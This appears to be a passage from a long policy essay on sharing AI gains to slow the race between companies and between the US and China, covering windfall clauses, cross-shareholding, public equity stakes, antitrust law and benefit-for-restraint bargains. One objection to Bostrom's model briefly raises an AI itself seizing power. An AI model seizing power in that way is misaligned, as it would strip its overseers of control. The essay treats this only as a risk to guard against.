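The proposed brackets would do very little for safety. A company could earn $1.2 trillion a year in today's economy and still give away less than 1% of its profit, so winning the race would be almost as tempting as before. Even a company earning 5% of world product would keep 84% of its profit. If both companies in the earlier race example pledged 16% of the prize to causes they valued at 80 cents on the dollar, the winner's safety would rise only from 0.40 to 0.46, compared with 0.72 if they pledged half. A much steeper clause would do more for safety, but companies would be less willing to sign it and would find it harder to defend to shareholders.

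The effect also depends on what a losing company thinks of the causes the money would support. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three ways to spend it. Experts could make grants to whatever improves welfare most, a trust could hold the money for everyone alive in equal shares, or a fund could pay for teams that apply AI to problems such as disease and poverty.

The AI fund might appeal most to companies that lose the race, because it might give them some influence and some business. AI companies would help govern the fund, and its teams could hire AI researchers and pay for existing AI systems. But the clause becomes less of a gift to the public as more of the money goes to competitors.

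If an American company wins the AI race and the United States taxes it, most of the benefit stays in the United States. O'Keefe and colleagues mention that a windfall clause could guarantee every country a yearly amount, possibly in proportion to its population. If the payments were proportional, China would get about a sixth of them. This might make an American victory somewhat less unwelcome to the Chinese government, provided it believed the company would keep paying.

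If only some companies sign, the clause could make the race worse. Investors would prefer companies that can keep all their profits, so the more public-spirited ones might fall behind. O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving new investors special shares with a claim on windfall profits that ranks ahead of the public's. But if new shares are exempt, the company can keep selling them and use the money to buy back the old ones, until the clause covers almost nothing. Bova and colleagues' condition that every competitor must sign would avoid the need for an exemption, because investors would have no unsigned competitor to prefer.

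### Where things stand in 2026

As of December 2026, no leading AI company appears to have signed a binding windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues compared one variant of their proposal to OpenAI's profit cap, which limited what early investors could earn, but the cap was part of OpenAI's own structure, not a contract that other companies could join.

One of their three spending plans grew into an organization. *The Windfall Trust*, by the Future of Life Institute, described research into a fund that would belong to all of humanity and pay people an income, starting with the most economically vulnerable. One possible source of money was a windfall clause that would take effect at about 1% of world output. By late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

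The new organization, also called the Windfall Trust, now works mainly with governments. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls it a "policy accelerator", and Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents policy options for officials preparing for economic disruption. Yelizarova, one of the trust's founding researchers, still argues for a worldwide payment, in the form of a global dividend system, in *The Missing Institution*. The trust is also still in touch with the companies. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a workshop that the two organizations held in July 2026, with people from leading AI labs among the 46 participants. They discussed how to prepare for different economic futures but did not negotiate a contract.

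The closest thing to a windfall clause is a fund that Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund would start with 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, such as workers harmed by AI. Diamandis (2026), in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, cites reports that valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion before it went public, which would make the first 5% worth $75 billion to $100 billion.

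In some ways this is better than the 2020 draft. The fund gets shares at the start instead of waiting for profits that may never appear, and a company cannot shrink the fund by reinvesting. The fund could also become fairly large. If the 50% rises compound, a tenfold increase in Anthropic's value would allow five additions and bring the fund to 15% of the company. That is close to the 16% of profits that the brackets take from a company earning 5% of world product.

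But Anthropic's board decides whether to make the later payments, which would be a debt under a windfall clause. The fund is also a wholly owned subsidiary, so Anthropic controls the shares until the fund gives them away. A distributor with its own trustees could sue if the money didn't arrive, but a subsidiary is unlikely to sue its parent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported three days after the announcement that the company had not yet disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. A separate trust provides some outside check on the board by electing four of its seven directors, according to Zinner. Still, a competitor deciding whether it can accept losing to Anthropic has little reason to count on the fund, which promises competitors nothing and depends on future directors to grow.

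A law could remove the disadvantage of signing alone by binding every company in a country at once. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed an American AI Wealth Fund in a bill that cites the public funds Texas and Alaska have run for decades. Such a fund could continue even if one company changed its mind about sharing, but an American law would still let Chinese competitors keep all their gains.

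## Guaranteed equity in AI companies

A share in an AI company is property from the day its owner receives it, whereas a windfall clause creates a debt that may never come due. The share's price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, so it rises if the company pulls ahead in the race, long before any windfall arrives. An owner who doubts that the winner will keep its promises can sell before the race ends.

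Equity also removes the problem of reinvestment, because shareholders own part of everything the company buys. They can still lose out, since the company may choose not to pay dividends or may shrink their percentage stake by issuing new shares to other people.

A laggard that owns part of the leader has a reason to let it win, but it loses that reason if it sells the shares and spends the money on its own research. A deal meant to slow a race would therefore have to forbid sales for some time.

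### Two rivals that own a fifth of each other

Suppose that the two companies in the earlier safety-test example each own 20% of the other, an arrangement called cross-shareholding. If company A wins the prize of 100, A is worth 100 plus a fifth of company B's value, and B is worth a fifth of A's value. This makes A worth 104.2 and B worth 20.8. Outside investors own the other 80% of each company, so A's outside investors end up with 83.3 and B's with 16.7.

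The table shows what one company's outside investors can expect on average.

| What the two companies do | No cross-shareholding | Each owns 20% of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 50 | 50 |
| This company skips, its rival tests | 54 | 51.7 |
| This company tests, its rival skips | 40 | 42.3 |
| Both skip | 45 | 45 |

Skipping the test when its rival tests still gains a company 1.7, down from 4, so both companies skip. Each would have to own more than 40% of the other before testing was the better response to a rival that tests. For testing to be better whatever the rival did, each would have to own about 56% of the other, which would make them close to a single company.

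Smaller stakes have a larger effect in the other race models, where companies can become slightly more careful instead of choosing between two extremes. In the contest for a prize of 100, each company's spending falls from 25 to 20, because a company that takes money from its rival bears a fifth of the loss itself. In the race with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.40 to 0.55 if each company values the other's money half as much as its own.

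A swap is easiest to arrange while the companies are worth about the same, because they can exchange 20% stakes without any cash. If one company is worth twice as much as the other, 20% of the less valuable company buys only 10% of the more valuable one. A swap also doesn't weaken the motive of a founder who wants to be first for reasons other than money.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

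*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) applies the idea to countries. One or more companies would develop AGI under their home government's rules, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. Bostrom regards the present situation as a rough version of this, since several major AI developers and chip suppliers are already publicly traded.

In his main example, a single American company leads the work, and foreign investors, including those from rival powers, can buy shares in it. Each country might be limited to around 20%. Some shares would carry one vote and others 10 or 1,000, and only citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI could buy the shares with more votes.

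Foreign owners would need assurance that the United States would not seize the company once it became very valuable. Bostrom suggests that American leaders pledge not to nationalize it or tax it punitively, ideally in laws and treaties. The company could keep data centers and model weights in several countries, so that a seizure would miss part of its assets. As a more elaborate safeguard, a group of countries could hold cryptographic keys for sending regular messages to the company's American data centers, which would shut down if too few messages arrived. Powerful Americans who owned shares would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

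Letting rivals buy part of the leading project should improve safety by giving them less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Bostrom says that owning shares might make rival projects less urgent or smaller, but that it is "certainly not enough" to end them today. China might continue with its own project even if it owned a lot of the American company and trusted the United States to respect its property, because the American government could still refuse to export the best AI. China would then have dividends but a weaker military. Bostrom thinks shares could tip the balance if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe.

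The 20% limit would allow a fairly large financial consolation. If Chinese investors held 20% and Americans held the rest, China would receive a quarter as much as the United States. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that expected the loser to get 30% of the winner's gains would need only about half as much fear as usual to keep to a joint pause. So a 20% stake might have most of that effect, provided the Chinese government counted its investors' gains as its own and cared only about wealth.

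One critic, who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic because of the danger from AI, objected that the model would give a vast fortune to founders and early investors who had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating money that people invested under the existing rules. Governments could still tax the largest gains more heavily, for example by adding 10% on gains above $1 trillion, as long as rates stayed well below 100%.

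Another objection was that foreign governments would not believe any American guarantee. He called this an overstatement, because foreigners still buy American assets and the interest rate on 30-year government bonds is not especially high by historical standards. But bond prices mostly reflect whether the United States will repay its debts in ordinary times. Its treatment of rivals' property is a better guide. The United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and a 2024 American law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. A Chinese fund that owned a fifth of the leading AI company would have to expect similar treatment in a crisis. It is also unclear whether a government with a decisive advantage would honor the guarantee.

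Others objected that the model does nothing to prevent a company, or the AI itself, from seizing power. Bostrom answered that every proposal for developing AGI has this problem, and that his at least lets either the company or the government refuse to go ahead. He accepted that the model is a poor fit for people who want to stop AGI altogether.

Wider investment could also speed up the race by giving companies more money. Foreign buyers could reduce this effect by buying shares only from existing shareholders. The company would receive no cash from those sales, though a higher share price would still help it raise money later.

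### Evidence from airlines and drug startups

Economists have studied a related arrangement called common ownership, in which the same investors own shares in several competitors. An investor with equal stakes in two airlines gains nothing when one takes passengers from the other, and loses money when they cut fares to compete.

Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, compared ticket prices on American routes from 2001 to 2014 with the overlap between the airlines' owners. They estimated that common ownership had raised fares by 3% to 7% on the average route. They also looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, which combined the airline shares of two large asset managers. Fares rose more on routes where this deal increased the overlap more.

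Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) disputed this in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. The original study's index of common ownership combines who owns and controls the airlines with each airline's share of passengers on a route. The 2022 paper traced the link between the index and fares to the passenger shares, which can move together with fares for many reasons other than common ownership. The original result also depended on treating shareholders of bankrupt airlines as if they were still in control.

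It is therefore unclear whether common ownership affected fares at all, and nobody has shown convincingly how it would. Large index funds rarely tell airlines what to charge. Even a 7% rise in fares would reflect a small reduction in competition compared with what might be needed in a dangerous AI race.

Drug development is a closer comparison, since startups there compete to finish similar products first. Li, Liu and Taylor (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, found that venture capital firms that had invested in competing drug startups tended to hold back projects and withhold funding at the lagging startup. In the AI race models, the laggard is the competitor whose restraint matters most. However, venture capital firms often sit on a startup's board and decide whether it gets its next round of funding, which gives them far more influence than an ordinary shareholder.

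### The investors that OpenAI and Anthropic share

In September 2026, the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* reported that Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion from roughly 300 investors, and OpenAI more than $180 billion from roughly 230. In February 2026, TechCrunch counted at least a dozen OpenAI investors that had also backed Anthropic, including Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund.

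Some of the largest technology companies have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, or agreed to. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and then agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers, agreed in early 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia, which sells chips to the whole industry, has invested in both.

These holdings are often lopsided. Microsoft's $5 billion would have bought between 1% and 2% of Anthropic at the valuation reported when it made the agreement. If a dollar of value moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Microsoft would lose about 27 cents and gain one or two cents, so it would still much prefer OpenAI to win.

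Google comes closest to the cross-shareholding example. It develops its own Gemini models and, according to court documents from 2025, owned about 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights or a board seat. If Anthropic beat Google to a valuable product, Google would still get about 14 cents of each dollar Anthropic gained.

None of this has visibly slowed OpenAI or Anthropic. The shared investors have mostly helped fund the race, and there is no public sign that any of them has asked either company to hold back for the other's benefit. Amodei based his call for a slower pace on the dangers of AI, not on the interests of investors who own stakes in both companies. The companies might have raced even harder with separate owners, but that seems hard to test.

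There are good reasons to expect shared investors to do little to slow AI companies down. Most own too little of either company to influence it. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic could also lose on both if they slowed down together while a competitor outside its portfolio, such as a Chinese company, did not. And some investors may not want any company to slow down, because they expect faster progress to make the whole industry more valuable.

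### Shares for the American public

In 2026 American politicians and AI companies began discussing public ownership. OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute. Senator Sanders went much further in June with the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), the bill would make certain AI companies transfer 50% of their equity to a government fund overseen by a seven-person commission. The government would also get votes and seats on the companies' boards.

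Sanders estimates that the fund would hold nearly $7 trillion (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*). The money would pay for health care, education and housing, as well as direct payments. Sanders's office gave a figure of $1,000 a year for every American, which would use about 5% of the fund annually.

President Trump was also enthusiastic, though less specific. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters in June (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). According to Zuckerman, Trump planned to meet AI executives and promised that the public would "become very rich".

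News emerged in early July that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued the stake at $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same percentage, but no other developer had indicated that it would. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably require an act of Congress. Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt.

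Little has come of these proposals so far. The Congressional Research Service noted in August that the White House had released no details as of July, and that companies or their shareholders might challenge Sanders's bill as unconstitutional. As of December, no leading AI company appears to have given the government any shares.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Sanders will then have a Senate majority behind him, but his attention seems to have moved from owning AI companies to restraining them. He wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). He and allies in the House are also promoting a bill that would require AI companies to get government permits for advanced work, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*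 (Wilkins, 2026).

### Who gets paid, and what a government owner would want

All of these plans pay Americans. The Chinese government would get nothing and might feel less secure, because an American AI company would become partly an arm of the American state. Allies might worry too. Quartz calls this "the Huawei problem in reverse", after the Chinese telecommunications company that the United States distrusts because of its ties to Beijing.

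Sanders's bill would also undermine open global investment. A foreign investor who owns 20% of a company would own 10% after the transfer, the kind of loss Bostrom wants governments to promise never to impose.

The losing American company gets no share of the winner's gains either. Taking half of every company's shares leaves the original investors with as much reason to skip a safety test as before, just as giving half the prize to the public would. Sanders's version might still slow a race between American companies, because the government would own half of each competitor and have the votes to influence them all. It would gain nothing from one company cutting corners to beat another.

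But a government owner might also want the whole industry to grow faster. Axios points out that the government would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request six days before news of the talks came out. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that public ownership would give the government a reason to make sure these companies never fail.

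The example of Intel gives some support to this worry. The government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker in 2025. The Commerce Secretary later phoned other technology executives to ask them to consider Intel when they needed chips, according to Patterson and Mallaby in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Mallaby suspects that Altman hopes for similar help, and warns that a government might support a company it partly owns even when doing so harms national security.

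A 5% stake would change the government's finances less than this suggests. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, and 5% of the remainder would bring its share to about 25%. A 50% stake would bring it to about 60%. If the fund held $7 trillion in AI companies, a safety rule that cut their value by a tenth would cost the public $700 billion, or roughly $2,000 per person. Even senators who favored the rule might hesitate to defend that loss to voters who expected payments from the fund.

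Norway has a partial answer to this problem. Its government invests oil revenue in shares of thousands of companies around the world, as Zuckerman describes, so the public's wealth depends less on oil. An American fund could likewise gradually sell its AI shares and buy shares in other industries. The government would then have less reason to favor AI growth, but the public would miss some of the gains if AI shares kept rising.

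### Antitrust law

A sharing deal between rivals is meant to make them compete less, and American antitrust law exists largely to prevent such agreements. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Clayton Act prohibits a company from buying shares in another if the effect may be to substantially lessen competition. The Clayton Act exempts shares bought solely as an investment, but two AI companies that swapped shares to slow their race could hardly claim that exemption.

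In *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court held that two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, had acted illegally by setting prices together and dividing their pooled profits in a fixed ratio, even though they kept separate newsrooms. The court observed that pooling profits reduces the incentive to compete for readers and advertisers. AI companies would be pooling profits specifically to reduce their incentive to compete.

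AI companies could argue that less competition would save lives, but the US Supreme Court has rejected a similar defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that Congress had already chosen competition, and that a professional society could not overrule that choice on safety grounds.

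The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Public statements are fairly weak evidence of an agreement. A signed contract to share profits would be much stronger evidence, and a waiver for safety talks would not cover such a contract.

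A windfall clause that paid only the public would be less risky, because the companies would not be paying each other. It would still carry some risk if every competitor agreed to sign the same clause, as Bova and colleagues propose.

Bostrom suggests that the government could waive antitrust enforcement for a single AGI company that bought up its competitors. But customers could still sue, as the September case shows. Companies that wanted to own large parts of each other would probably need an exemption from Congress. The newspapers got one in 1970, a year after they lost in court.

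## Benefit-sharing between states in return for restraint

Governments can make deals that companies cannot. Antitrust law does not stop governments from agreeing to compete less, and a government can promise restraint on behalf of every company in its territory. Governments can also offer things other than money in return for restraint, such as chips, medicines or military protection.

### Two bargains

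*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen 2024) describes two deals the United States might offer. In one, countries join a coalition that follows common safety rules, and the United States shares enough of AI's benefits to make joining worthwhile. In the other, competitors accept that the United States will stay ahead, which lets the American project slow down and do more testing and safety research. For example, the United States might give a competitor specialized AI models useful mainly for defense. In return, the competitor would stop some of its riskiest AI development and promise not to steal American model weights.

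Justen would also reward allies for protecting the American lead. Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, might get money and military protection for keeping the United States supplied and supporting tighter export controls on competitors. This would widen the lead without the rival's consent, so it might make the rival more hostile.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) gives a fuller plan for a coalition. Its members would regulate their own frontier AI developers to prevent catastrophes, share benefits with countries that would otherwise get few, and keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from nonmembers. An international body would set standards, and its experts and other member countries would check that each member met them. Members could expel a country that broke the rules and cut it off from advanced chips.

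That threat is serious because the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain when O'Keefe was writing. A single Dutch company, ASML, made the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Chips for Peace would require the United States to restrain its own companies too, which a deal that only protected the American lead would not guarantee. Justen warns that the American project might use its lead to build new models faster than it could make them safe.

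### Why a state might accept

Most countries have no realistic prospect of building frontier AI, so they would lose almost nothing by promising not to, and access to another country's AI could be worth a lot to them. Sharing can also be fairly cheap for the leader, because once a company has trained a model or discovered a drug, supplying one more country costs far less than the original research did.

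Payment could also discourage free-riding. All countries may be better off if everyone follows safety standards, but each may prefer to leave the burden to others. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a Centre for the Governance of AI report by Dennis and colleagues, suggests sharing AI benefits only with countries that take part, so that those that stay out miss the benefits.

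A rival would give up much more, but it would also benefit from a safer leader, because a disaster would hurt it too. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' race model, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. If the laggard slows down until the lead is 0.4, safety rises to 0.8 and both sides' expected payoffs double.

If enmity is 1, the laggard gets nothing however safe the leader is, so it has no reason to slow down without compensation. But the leader's payoff still doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4, so it could offer the laggard a share of that gain.

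The model assumes the leader will use a bigger lead to be more careful. A real laggard would have to worry that the leader would use that lead to build weapons instead.

Countries that distrust each other sometimes share useful technology. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. Sharing this data also protects American satellites, so the United States has a reason to keep sharing it regardless of what China does in return. Exchanging benefits for restraint in AI is harder because each side has to give up something it wants.

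### What a government could offer

The best payment would be valuable to the recipient but useless for building frontier AI.

| Offer | Value to the recipient | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it help the recipient race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | High, because it can buy anything | Only future payments | Yes, if the recipient can buy chips and hire researchers |
| Chips | High for countries with enough power and engineers | Hardly, after delivery | Yes, directly |
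| Computing time in the cloud | High for countries with engineers but few data centers | Yes, at once | Yes, unless the provider prevents training |
| Monitored access to AI models | High where people have electricity and internet access | Yes, at once | Somewhat, because AI can help with AI research |
| Medicines | High almost everywhere | Supplies yes, knowledge no | Very little |
| Defensive technology | High for countries facing the relevant threat | Equipment no, updates and data yes | Usually little |

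The giver and the recipient have different interests in whether benefits can be revoked. O'Keefe worries that a country could break the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it had received. The giver would therefore prefer to offer something it can switch off. But Justen points out that a promise of revocable benefits has to be more credible than a promise of irrevocable ones. A country that closed its own AI program in return for access to American models would have neither if that access were revoked.

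A country that has learned to make a medicine can keep making it whatever happens to the agreement, and the medicine won't help it train AI. A large package of new medicines might therefore be one of the safest benefits to offer, although it would do little to reassure a government that mainly feared military defeat.

Money is the most flexible payment, and Dennis and colleagues suggest that recipients may prefer it to goods of equal value. A rival could spend the money on AI, but it would help less if export controls kept the rival from buying the best chips. The rival could still use the money to develop its own chips.

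Access to models is worth less in countries that lack the infrastructure to use them. According to Dennis and colleagues, about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. In early 2025, a standard paid ChatGPT subscription cost at least 20% of the average income in low-income countries. Some of these countries would probably gain more from better electricity and internet service than from a more capable model.

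Monitored access may also help a rival more than it used to, because the rival could use an American model to speed up its own AI research. Justen suggests limits such as offering models one to three generations old, restricting them to a field like healthcare, or slowing them down. These limits would make the access a weaker incentive for restraint.

Cloud providers could let customers run existing models but not train new ones. Dennis and colleagues suggest that providers could classify customers' computing jobs by what they do, and that future chips might enforce limits themselves. O'Keefe cautions that nobody knows how well such hardware would resist a determined government.

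Defensive technology, such as better cybersecurity and early detection of biological attacks, might reassure a rival more than money would. But some defenses can be destabilizing. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles would have less to fear from starting a war, and Justen warns that sharing missile defenses could upset the existing balance of deterrence.

### Paying a rival and paying everyone else

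Payments to countries outside the race can still make the world safer by keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, preventing companies from moving to places with weak rules, and reducing the number of future competitors. But they don't remove the pressure on the leading countries to race each other. If the United States persuaded 100 countries that would never have built AI programs to agree not to build them, it would still face the same competition from China.

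China would have to restrain one of the two strongest AI industries in the world. Justen doubts that ordinary benefits would be enough to persuade it to do this and thinks the United States might have to share power. Dennis and colleagues suggest that an extremely dominant United States could offer competitors limited benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect such an offer to be politically harder than helping poorer countries.

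O'Keefe leaves open whether China should be allowed to join Chips for Peace. If China learned to make advanced chips without foreign help, the coalition could no longer threaten to cut off its supply, and a coalition without China would be much weaker. Access to American chips will be worth less to China as its own chips improve, so the United States has a reason to make an offer early.

Access to American chips may already be worth less to China than American officials expected. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under license is the H200. In November 2026 U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, China is passing up better chips partly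 to avoid depending on the United States. It seems unlikely to slow its AI development in exchange for more of the same chips, though it might want the newer ones it cannot buy.

### Objections to paying for restraint

If the United States pays countries to limit their AI programs, a country with a more advanced program can ask for more money. Justen warns that states might therefore speed up their programs before negotiating. Similarly, some chemical plants in a United Nations carbon-credit scheme apparently produced extra amounts of a powerful greenhouse gas to earn credits for destroying it.

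One solution is to base payments on the size of each country's program at a past date. Another is to base them on population or income instead. Either could work for countries outside the race, since the United States would not need most of them to agree. But a serious rival could reject the formula and demand more, because the deal would be worth little without its participation.

Shared technology may also spread. A recipient could misuse it, have it stolen or become a competitor. Justen notes that Atoms for Peace, the American program that shared civilian nuclear technology, may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that shared technology might bring a laggard close enough to winning that it joins a race it would otherwise have avoided.

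In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety in a close race depends on the ratio of the lead to the enmity, which gives a rough test for such gifts. If a gift of chips cuts the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the race becomes more dangerous unless enmity also falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or lower. Medicines would pass the test if they reduced enmity at all, because they leave the lead unchanged. Gifts that are useless for racing therefore do better on this test, but some proposed pacts share technology so that the laggard can still threaten to race if the leader breaks its promises.

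Justen also worries that if the United States offered China an enormous sum to slow down, Chinese leaders might conclude that AI was the key to future power and work on it even harder. This objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because by late 2026 the American government was officially calling AI "super intelligence" and both presidents were discussing it at summits. A very large offer could still suggest that the United States expected a breakthrough soon. Including AI in a wider agreement on trade and security would make the offer harder to interpret.

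Finally, the money may never arrive. Dennis and colleagues point out that in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries met the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. Voters might be even less willing to pay a rival. The most durable offers may be ones that also benefit the giver, such as subsidized AI services that win long-term customers for its companies.

### What governments have offered by late 2026

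Nearly all existing programs serve countries outside the race, and their main purposes are development, trade and influence. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI to fund training and widen access to AI in developing countries. Dennis and colleagues report that the U.S. Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million in financing for foreign purchases of American AI technology between January 2020 and September 2023. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a larger effort to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications.

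The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025 was probably the closest the United States came to selling chips in return for promises. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the rule divided the world into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. China was in the most restricted group. Countries in the middle group could get more chips if their governments agreed to American conditions on security and export controls. These conditions would have protected the chips but not slowed anyone's AI development. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

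A country might also hold back without promising anything if it could get good enough AI from someone else. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended helping other countries use valuable AI applications, partly so that fewer of them would want their own frontier computing power. It also supported building data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States.

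Pax Silica is an American-led diplomatic framework that aims to secure the supply chain for AI. Israel and Qatar joined it within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). The framework resembles Justen's proposal to reward allies that help the United States stay ahead.

China makes its own offers to poorer countries. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative promises help with AI infrastructure and access to AI services. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organization that might be based in Shanghai, as Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China* reported. According to Just Security, China's strategy is to present itself as a champion of global cooperation, in opposition to American export controls.

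Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, compare these efforts to the rivalry over foreign aid. They fear that such offers will strengthen the United States and China without giving poorer countries much control over AI. US-Chinese rivalry also makes it harder to demand restraint, because a country that dislikes one side's conditions can turn to the other. O'Keefe warned that Chips for Peace might have to compete with Chinese technology offers that had fewer conditions.

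The United Nations has mostly provided forums for discussion. Its AI advisory body called for benefit-sharing to support development, and member states agreed in 2024 to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Dennis and colleagues suggest using that dialogue to negotiate more ambitious plans. The United Nations has no frontier AI or advanced chips of its own, so it would depend on contributions from countries and companies that have them.

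### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that they also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The dialogue is supposed to cover risks and benefits, but the governments agreed only to discuss the benefits, not to share them.

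Before the next summit, Bessent added that the US and China would share methods for testing AI models and alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development.

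EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. Three days earlier, the U.S. Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers could rent in overseas data centers. These restrictions are close to the opposite of offering computing power in return for restraint.

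The two presidents agreed on one form of restraint. Bessent said afterward that humans would always take part in military decisions that used AI, AsiaOne reported. Neither government appears to have compensated the other for this promise, which limits how they use AI in war rather than how fast they develop it. Bessent also said American labs needed to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, and he did not offer to use that lead to slow down.

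It is unclear what happened to the November round. On November 24, the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. The commentary suggested that the two countries discuss what developers must do before releasing an AI system. A shared standard for this could slow both countries' companies without either government paying the other.

As of early December, neither the US nor China appears to have publicly offered the other any AI benefits in return for slower development. The trade talks would be a natural place to make such an offer, since the two governments already exchange concessions there. They have proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each other, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

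## Why money alone may not compensate the loser

A government will hold back in exchange for tariff cuts or medicines only if it wants them more than it wants to win the race. It would take little money to satisfy a competitor that cared only about getting rich, but many of the people now in the race say they have other goals.

### Why a small share might be enough

Suppose two equally matched competitors are racing, and AI will make the winner a thousand times richer and leave the loser no richer. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion then matters no more than going from $1 million to $2 million. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so an even chance of it is worth as much as five guaranteed doublings. Those would make a competitor 32 times richer, which is only 3.2%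 of the winner's thousandfold increase.

More exactly, if x is the guaranteed multiple of today's wealth that is as good as the gamble, then

log x = ½ log 1,000 + ½ log 1

which makes x the square root of 1,000, or about 31.6. The winner would hardly notice the cost. Giving up 3.2% of a thousandfold fortune takes away less than a twentieth of one doubling.

In the earlier safety-test example, the loser needed about 36% of the prize. If the companies value each doubling of their wealth equally, rather than each dollar, and a disaster would leave both no richer than they are today, the loser needs only about 4.5%. If a disaster would leave them worse off than today, an even smaller share would be enough.

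The result depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as wealth grows. If satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, the guaranteed share has to be about 27%. The logarithmic assumption probably suits governments better than companies. Shareholders who own stock in many companies can absorb one company's defeat, so they may want its managers to value every extra dollar equally.

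### Caring about shares instead of amounts

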